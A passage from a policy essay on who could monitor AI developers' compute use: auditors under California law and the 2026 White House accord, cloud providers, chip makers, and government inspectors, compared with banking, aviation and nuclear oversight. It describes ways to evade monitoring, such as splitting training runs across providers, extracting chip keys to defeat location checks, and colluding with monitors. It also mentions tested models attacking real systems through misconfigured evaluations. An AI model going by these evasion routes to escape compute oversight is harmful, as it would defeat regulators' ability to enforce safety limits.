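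SB 813 does not require any AI company to engage one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so a company with a violation to hide could decline to be audited. A company might still choose an audit to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit, since the law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant evidence in a case about harm from AI.

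The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the agency must set up a public registry by January 2029, after which nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, or take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

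Legislators weakened one safeguard. The earlier text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the general ban on conflicts of interest applied. Talented engineers might avoid auditing if it closed off too many other jobs, which is one argument for a short waiting period. But the final law does little to stop auditors from favouring a company in the hope of a later job.

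Both California laws cover audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Neither is aimed at compute, and SB 813 never mentions it. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an auditor might have to check a company's FLOP count to decide whether the law covers a model. That check would be limited to one declared model and would not detect unexplained chip-hours elsewhere.

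Anthropic has proposed a stronger requirement, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Developers of advanced AI would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would review the company's risk report and could publish its disagreements. It would have to keep some details confidential, including a model's architecture, cost and size. Outsiders could use those details to estimate how much compute the company had used, so the evaluator might be unable to reveal the compute figures either. A compute rule would need an exception that let the evaluator report them to the regulator.

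In the essay that accompanied this proposal, Dario Amodei said that models above a compute threshold should undergo mandatory tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Someone would still have to check whether the company had counted its compute correctly, because that count would determine which models were tested.

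Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the agreement is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. In December, after meeting administration officials, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, CNA (2026) reported. They aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January 2027.

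The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The board committee could provide some separation between the auditor and the managers being assessed, as audit committees do in financial reporting. But its members owe their duties to the company, and a director might see a forbidden training run as a commercial opportunity. The auditors judge whether controls on model behaviour work, including those meant to prevent models from hacking into other systems, but they don't account for compute.

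Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for not defining independence, who is qualified to conduct the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from the rules Desai recommends, which include minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. But she is right about the accord's wording, since no explicit term prevents a firm that designed a company's controls from auditing them.

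Only Gujarat's reform, included in the table for comparison, takes both the choice of auditor and the payment out of the audited company's hands.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Is compute use in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | An outside body, at random | A central pool | No; the subject is pollution |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | The company, under terms meant to prevent shopping for leniency | Not settled; the proposal urges a search for alternatives | As evidence about how a company uses its chips |
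| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay, but not according to the result | Not directly |
| Anthropic's proposal | The developer | The developer, presumably | As a trigger for tests |
| White House Accord | The company | The company, presumably | No |

These arrangements may be adequate for their own purposes, because a company that wants to know whether its safeguards work has a reason to hire a good evaluator and listen to it. Under a compute cap, the audited company might instead want the auditor to fail. The reforms tested in Gujarat are designed for that situation, but nobody has yet applied them to AI.

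### When the evaluator creates the risk

An independent auditor can also cause harm by making mistakes. In 2026, incidents occurred during tests of AI models at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta attributed its incidents to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that tests the security risks of AI models. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator may have to encourage it to attack a computer system. If the evaluator has not properly isolated the test from the internet, the model may be able to attack a real system.

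Meta had a reason to place the blame elsewhere when it gave its explanation. An investigator would want to see the test settings and find out who approved them and what each company knew about the connection to outside networks. The evaluator would be mainly responsible if it had full control of the settings, but the two companies would share responsibility if Meta's engineers had supplied or approved them.

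A compute auditor would bring its own equipment and software into a sensitive building. A badly installed network tap could interrupt a training run worth millions of dollars. The trusted cluster that re-runs an operator's work would hold the operator's models and its customers' data, and might be easier for a thief to attack than the operator's own systems. An auditor that served 20 operators would be a particularly attractive target.

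These risks are a reason to test auditors' technical skill as well as their independence before they enter a site. The operator and auditor could both sign a record of how the equipment is configured, and a third party could test whether the re-execution cluster is isolated. The auditor should also carry insurance for damage it causes, separate from its liability for a false report. Operators should not be able to use these risks to keep auditors out indefinitely, so the regulator would need the power to decide when the precautions were good enough.

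## Could cloud providers and chip makers monitor their customers?

A cloud provider already runs the data centre and records which customer used which chips for billing, whereas a hired auditor has to learn how a data centre works. A chip maker knows whom it sold to and can add monitoring features to its products. Several proposals would therefore have these companies monitor their customers on the government's behalf. The difficulty is that they would be monitoring the people who pay them, and a large chip rental is worth far more than an audit fee.

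### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that companies supplying large amounts of compute take on four roles:

- As securers, they protect the building, the network and the customer's models against theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether the chips did the kind of work the customer declared.
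- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The provider would keep most of its records private and share them only when the law required it, for example when the provider suspected a violation. It could also stop a forbidden run within minutes, while an auditor can only report it.

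Egan and Heim (2023) set out the identity check in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. "Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. Under the proposed scheme, the US government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would need new staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules because customers could otherwise rent compute abroad.

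Egan and Heim prefer this to a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A provider can end a rental at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip.

### What can a provider see without reading the data?

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already collect much of the information a monitor would want.

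| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly ever |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together on one large job | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
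| Activity inside each machine | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Code, training data, model settings | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally look |

Cloud providers can use billing records alone to confirm that many customers stayed below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If a customer rented all 20,000 chips at the example site for 50 days and ran them constantly at peak speed, the total would be only 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For a 100-day rental, the total would be about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation but would pass the threshold above 58%, so the provider would need measurements from the chips.

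A provider cannot tell from a bill whether the customer was training a model or running one, but it can look for the usual signs of a large training run. Heim and colleagues expected such runs in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. They cite software that identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly produced the test data by running the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and none was trying to disguise a job. Even with that accuracy, a provider that checked 200 large jobs would get about ten wrong.

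Without access to the code and data, a provider cannot tell whether a customer trained a model on biological sequences or ran a required safety test. It would also struggle to apply California's rule that later training counts towards a model's compute total, because it cannot tell whether two jobs six months apart involve the same model. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and install all the software themselves. The provider then cannot see most of what happens inside the machines, though it still controls the network.

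### Splitting a run between providers

A customer can also divide its work so that no provider sees all of it. Bank customers do the same when they split a large deposit to stay under a reporting limit, which is called structuring. If two providers each rented the customer 20,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, each would record about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither would know that the customer had used almost 1.4 × 10^26 in total.

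Heim and colleagues think structuring, or splitting a training run among providers to stay below the threshold, would be hard for the most advanced models. Each new generation has usually needed about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies could supply that much compute. This argument holds for runs far above the threshold, but not for a run 40% above it, which could be split between two providers.

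They suggest two remedies. Providers could report how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. In the example, this would catch the customer's use at both providers, since either set of chips could reach the threshold in 145 days. Providers could also exchange information about large customers. Because providers compete, this could raise antitrust problems. Customers would also want assurance that rivals learned nothing about their plans.

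### The US customer-identification rule

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule based on presidential orders signed by Donald Trump in 2021 and Joe Biden in 2023. It would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers, according to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*. They would also have had to report any foreign transaction that could produce a large AI model useful for malicious hacking.

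The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that providers would also have to ask Americans for documents to establish that they were not foreign. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* adds that a US privacy law forbids providers from disclosing some of the required information without a subpoena or other legal process. Heim and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by covering only the few customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model.

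The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting requirement but left Trump's 2021 order in place.

The BIS export rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has since introduced a different kind of customer check, based mainly on who owns the customer. The rule also covers computing power supplied through intermediaries, so providers may need to know their customers' customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

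A provider may not be able to tell whether a customer qualifies for one exception to the licence requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that no licence is needed if the chips only run a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A system that generates new content does not qualify. A provider that cannot read its customer's code would have to rely largely on the customer's word about which kind of system it runs.

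The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority, which Congress has not done. If a court struck down the rule, foreign data centres would lose their strongest reason under American export law to check who their customers are.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

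Chip makers could monitor something simpler than a customer's identity, namely where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

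distance ≤ (speed of light × response time) ÷ 2

Suppose a company says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. If the server receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

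A slow reply proves much less. If it took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the test is better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at proving that it was smuggled. The test also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and run the chip in China.

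Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components. Location checks help against smuggling and could help a monitor find undeclared data centres, but they would not detect a forbidden training run on a chip that was where it should be.

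### Congress and Nvidia turn to tracking

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let some existing business practices count as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). Chip makers would have had to report credible information that their products had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

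By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The deal that congressional leaders reached in December greatly improved the act's chances, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, as Eastland notes. The act's effect will depend heavily on which kind of monitoring the Commerce Department requires.

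Nvidia already offers monitoring software, though the law does not yet require it. Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026, consists of a program that customers install on their servers and an online service that Nvidia runs. The program reports each chip's location, power use and level of activity. On newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the software would do much against smuggling while customers could decline to use it.

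Nvidia has since made it harder for customers to decline the software. In early November it began requiring South-East Asian companies to use it to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the US. It also promised physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it disclosed no penalties for refusing.

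The software covers more than 100,000 chips. That equals 2.5% of the four million H100s that Baker and colleagues used to estimate replacement costs, and Nvidia has also sold many newer chips.

Physical inspections also have weaknesses. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers sent about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks and used replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court had ruled on the allegations. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they had each server cryptographically sign a message instead of just counting the servers.

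China's government treats tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and it says Fleet Intelligence can only read data and cannot switch a chip off. Customers can inspect the installed program because its code is public, but they cannot learn from it what the chip itself might do or what an American court or agency could order Nvidia to hand over.

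China and the United States each have grounds to suspect the other's companies. Heim and colleagues note that China legally requires companies to assist its intelligence services, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A national company might be an acceptable monitor for its own government's rules, but a rival state would have little reason to trust its findings.

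### What would an honest report cost?

If the 20,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, the customer pays about $350 million a year. A provider that reports the customer may lose that income, which is 175 times the $2 million fee of the audit firm in the earlier example. The provider might find another customer quickly when chips are scarce, but when they are plentiful it has a strong reason to accept an unconvincing explanation.

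Chip makers face a similar choice. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion, though journalists had by then found restricted chips sold openly in Shenzhen. He has also defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in two countries for suspected diversion, and said that Nvidia had counted every chip it deployed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang may be right about the count, but Nvidia had profited from sales to the customer it was vouching for.

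Nvidia announced its recent measures just before its executives were due to testify to Congress, which shows that outside pressure can change a chip maker's incentives. A chip maker that expects to lose its export licences has a reason to find smugglers, and it can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, which no auditor can do.

Many cloud companies also own part of the developers they supply. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". In the earlier collusion example, the operator could pass a tenth of its gain to the monitor without attracting attention. A monitor with a 27% stake in the developer would profit without any side deal, so a ban on gifts or secret contracts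 would not prevent it. If hiding a run added $500 million to the developer's value, the monitor's stake would gain $135 million.

The problem is worst where the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, because the provider is then reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would still make such companies keep the same records, so that none could avoid oversight by calling its use "internal". They would add protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, where necessary, direct inspections by the regulator.

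### How well do banks report on their customers?

Banks have monitored their customers on behalf of governments for decades, so they offer the best test of whether cloud providers and chip makers could do the same. US law requires banks to file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect money laundering, and regulators can fine them if they don't.

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how large fines can make these reports less useful. A bank is rarely certain that a payment is criminal. If it faces a heavy fine for missing a criminal payment and loses little by reporting an innocent one, it will report payments that it hardly suspects. The authorities then have trouble telling which reports matter. In the extreme case, the bank reports every payment, and its reports are no more informative than a list of its customers' transactions.

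A simplified version of the reasoning says that a monitor reports a customer when

p × F > c

- p is the chance that the customer has broken the rule and the authorities will find out.
- F is the fine for having failed to report it.
- c is what the report costs the monitor.

Suppose a cloud provider faces a $100 million fine for failing to report a violation, and each report costs it $10,000 in staff time. It will report any customer with more than a 0.01% chance of breaking the rules, which may be nearly all of them. Takáts recommends lower fines and charging the provider a fee for each report. A fee of $1 million would raise the cut-off to about 1%, giving the provider a reason to investigate before reporting.

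American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. No agency could examine each one closely, but unexamined reports can still be useful because investigators can search them when they open a new case.

TD Bank failed in the opposite way. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering and other offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Managers had held down compliance spending while the bank grew.

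The same condition can explain both outcomes. If a report has a 10% chance of driving away the customer that pays $350 million a year, c rises to about $35 million, and the provider won't report unless p is above 35%. A low chance of discovery has the same effect because it reduces p. TD Bank also saved money by not looking for suspicious activity, so it often had no suspicions to report. Heavy fines could therefore produce too many reports about small customers and too few about the largest ones.

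The analogy with banks holds best for identity checks and structuring, where providers can borrow banks' long-used methods. An agency should be less likely to be flooded with reports about compute, since only a few customers can afford a frontier training run and it could read a detailed report on each. The small numbers also make reports harder to keep secret. US banks are barred from telling customers that they have reported them, and a customer with many accounts may never guess which bank did. But a developer that rents from only one provider would know at once that an investigation had started there.

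Banks also see the payments that the law regulates, including the amount and the parties, whereas a cloud provider sees chips, hours and power and has to infer the rest. Missing a single violation could also do more harm under a compute cap than in banking. If providers did the monitoring, a regulator would still need to inspect the largest customers directly, along with every developer that runs its own data centre.

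## How well do government agencies monitor industry?

Unlike a private auditor or chip maker, a government agency can enter a data centre against its owner's wishes. Agencies have used such powers with very mixed results. Some had too little money or staff, some handed the work back to the companies they were meant to check, and some grew too friendly with those companies. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at commercial reactors for more than four decades.

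### What can only a government do?

A private auditor's access depends on a contract. If the operator of the site with 20,000 chips locks the auditor out, the auditor can complain or resign. A law can make it an offence to refuse a government inspector entry or withhold records. It can also require other companies to answer an agency's questions, such as asking the power company who is drawing 14 megawatts or a distributor where its last 5,000 chips went. Those answers are among the best chances of finding the four undeclared buildings in the earlier example, and a contract with the operator would not provide them.

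Governments can also grant inspectors security clearances, which allow them to read intelligence about a suspected hidden data centre and visit sites that do military work. If inspectors find a violation, the state can fine the operator or close the site, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences. The operator can appeal to a court, and the legislature can question the agency's head in public.

Courts limit these powers. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that a neutral inspection plan selected the business. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four that it had recognised: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining, and running automobile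 junkyards. A US compute law would therefore probably have to provide for warrants. Random inspections could satisfy the courts, though an operator might delay inspectors for some hours by insisting on a warrant.

### CAISSI and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has almost none of these powers. It is the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says its staff are some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

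In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the center's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for five data-centre audits at the prices assumed earlier. The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to run the center. In June officials told the center to stop publishing reports on models. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Burns's successor resigned after a few months.

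In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. Two former officials, also anonymous, then told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. The new chain of command is therefore less certain than the vacant director's post or the missing reports, which Congress began asking about in August.

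Some people quoted by the Associated Press think the change could help, because officials who work closer to the president might gain prominence and perhaps funding. They have a point, since good private advice may change more of a president's decisions than a published report he ignores. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's. The White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department prompted the change.

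But this influence lasts only as long as the White House wants the advice. Cairncross lost his post after the November elections, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The center would also find it harder to publish a finding that embarrassed a company the president favoured or cleared one he disliked. No statute defines its duties, so officials could stop its reports without asking Congress.

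A legal duty to publish might not be enough to keep a monitor's findings public. US law requires the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to post its annual reports online, but by August 2026 readers needed a Defense Department access card to open them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to work out American vulnerabilities from the reports. The defence secretary had already ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget. A compute monitor would hold similarly sensitive information, so a government that wanted to silence it could plausibly cite security as the reason.

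Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a public evaluator can work closely with a head of government and keep publishing. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI tests leading systems before release and publishes a report on trends in their capabilities. Transformer notes that documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American center found, although the companies might have left out some of the center's findings.

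The British department DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year until 2029/30 in its spending plans. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, which matches the Associated Press's comparison. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the American center's, apparently because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan toward the center's funding.

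AISI has no regulatory powers either. It relies on companies to give it their models, and a company that had trained a model in breach of the rules would have no reason to hand it over. CAISI would have the same weakness even with more money. In July, Transformer described two proposals for the center, neither of which had passed. One bill would write its role into law and authorise $20 million a year. A more ambitious draft included $100 million and would have the center license private auditors of AI models.

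### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

An agency that is short of staff may let the regulated company do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows Boeing to appoint employees who approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides on their promotions. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

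The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how much it had changed, and the pilots' manual left MCAS out. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it force the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

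Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The problem went beyond those two. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

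Ending delegation would be expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines had also built an excellent safety record while manufacturers did much of their own checking. The FAA erred by delegating work on a system that could crash an aircraft, and then relying on Boeing to report design changes.

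Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers appoint. The agency had also taken over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume inspecting some aircraft in alternate weeks. A compute agency could similarly have the operator's engineers reconcile routine logs in some weeks and government staff in others, to see whether the engineers found fewer problems than its own staff did. Government staff should always check the entries that determine whether a run crossed the threshold, and the operator should have to report any change in a declared workload.

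### Gifts and royalties at the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their platforms for safety. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that 19 employees, about a third of the staff in the agency's Denver royalty office, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. Some had also used illegal drugs or had sexual relationships with people from the industry.

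On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A month later the Interior Department's inspector general published a report on the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office of the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling. Inspectors there had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

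MMS has since become a standard example of a captured agency. The gifts and the job talks are good evidence of capture in those two offices, but neither office was responsible for the well that exploded. Understaffing affected the whole Gulf region. A departmental review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities there, or about one for every 54. The Pacific coast had five inspectors for 23 facilities.

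The agency's revenue also worked against its safety duties. Royalties and lease sales brought in billions of dollars a year, and safety inspectors who delayed drilling held up some of that money. Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, argues that MMS was largely following elected politicians' wishes for more oil and revenue. If he is right, stricter rules on gifts would have helped less than moving safety inspection to a separate agency. The government made that change after the spill, when it split MMS into three bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

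The same conflict could arise with compute. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which may not fit well with CAISI's work on safety. The department also contains BIS, which enforces chip export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. That share would give the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

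### Smuggled chips and the Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS has strong legal powers but few people to use them. It can demand exporters' records, impose large fines and cut companies off from American technology. Its export control officers visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one such officer for the whole of South-East Asia and Australia.

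Smugglers took an estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The middle estimate would fill seven data centres the size of the example site, and the low estimate would fill half of one.

Criminal investigators do catch some smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Prosecutors can reconstruct a scheme like this from bank and shipping records, but usually only after many of the chips have left the country.

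Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in 2024 to about $235 million for 2026. The money has to cover controls on many goods besides chips, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The November 2026 rule on remote access extended BIS's work to data centres around the world, many of which it has never visited.

More officers would solve only part of the problem, because BIS, as an American agency, has no right to enter sites abroad. In China, its officers need the Commerce Ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer, which can give the buyer time to prepare. Unless states agree on inspections by treaty, BIS depends on what suppliers and host governments are willing to show it.

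### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant in the United States. These resident inspectors live near the plant and work there full time. They watch safety tests, read maintenance records, attend meetings and can walk into the control room at night. The NRC began the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

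Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same "immediate unfettered access" as regular employees. The owner must also ensure that staff do not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Volkswagen and PIP, by contrast, knew when or how the official check would take place.

The NRC protects the inspectors' independence by normally limiting them to seven years at one plant and barring them from owning shares in nuclear companies. Plant owners pay fees that cover nearly all of the agency's budget, but Congress decides how much the agency can spend, and the owners cannot choose their inspectors. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits similarly separated paying for an audit from choosing the auditor.

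It is hard to say how much the programme has improved safety. American plants have become safer since 1979, but their owners also improved training and created their own inspection body, so the resident inspectors are not solely responsible. Inspectors may also find it hard to stay friendly but sceptical for seven years. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to a factory, and resident inspectors return to the same plant every day.

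The programme's best-known failure was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining roughly one centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage grew but had not found it. NRC staff had also drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but agency headquarters let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to reduce the financial cost to the owner largely drove that decision. Headquarters had been lenient even though it had received no gift.

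The NRC's formal independence has limits too. The law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of them.

Resident inspectors could still suit large data centres. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year in salary, training and support, placing two at each of 100 sites would cost $50 million a year. That is five times CAISSI's allocation but only $25 a year for each chip. Inspectors could watch repairs, notice an unfamiliar cable and talk to the night shift. They would still need logs and network taps to tell training from inference, and they would have to know enough about the work to recognise a bad explanation, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to do.

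### The EU AI Office's first months

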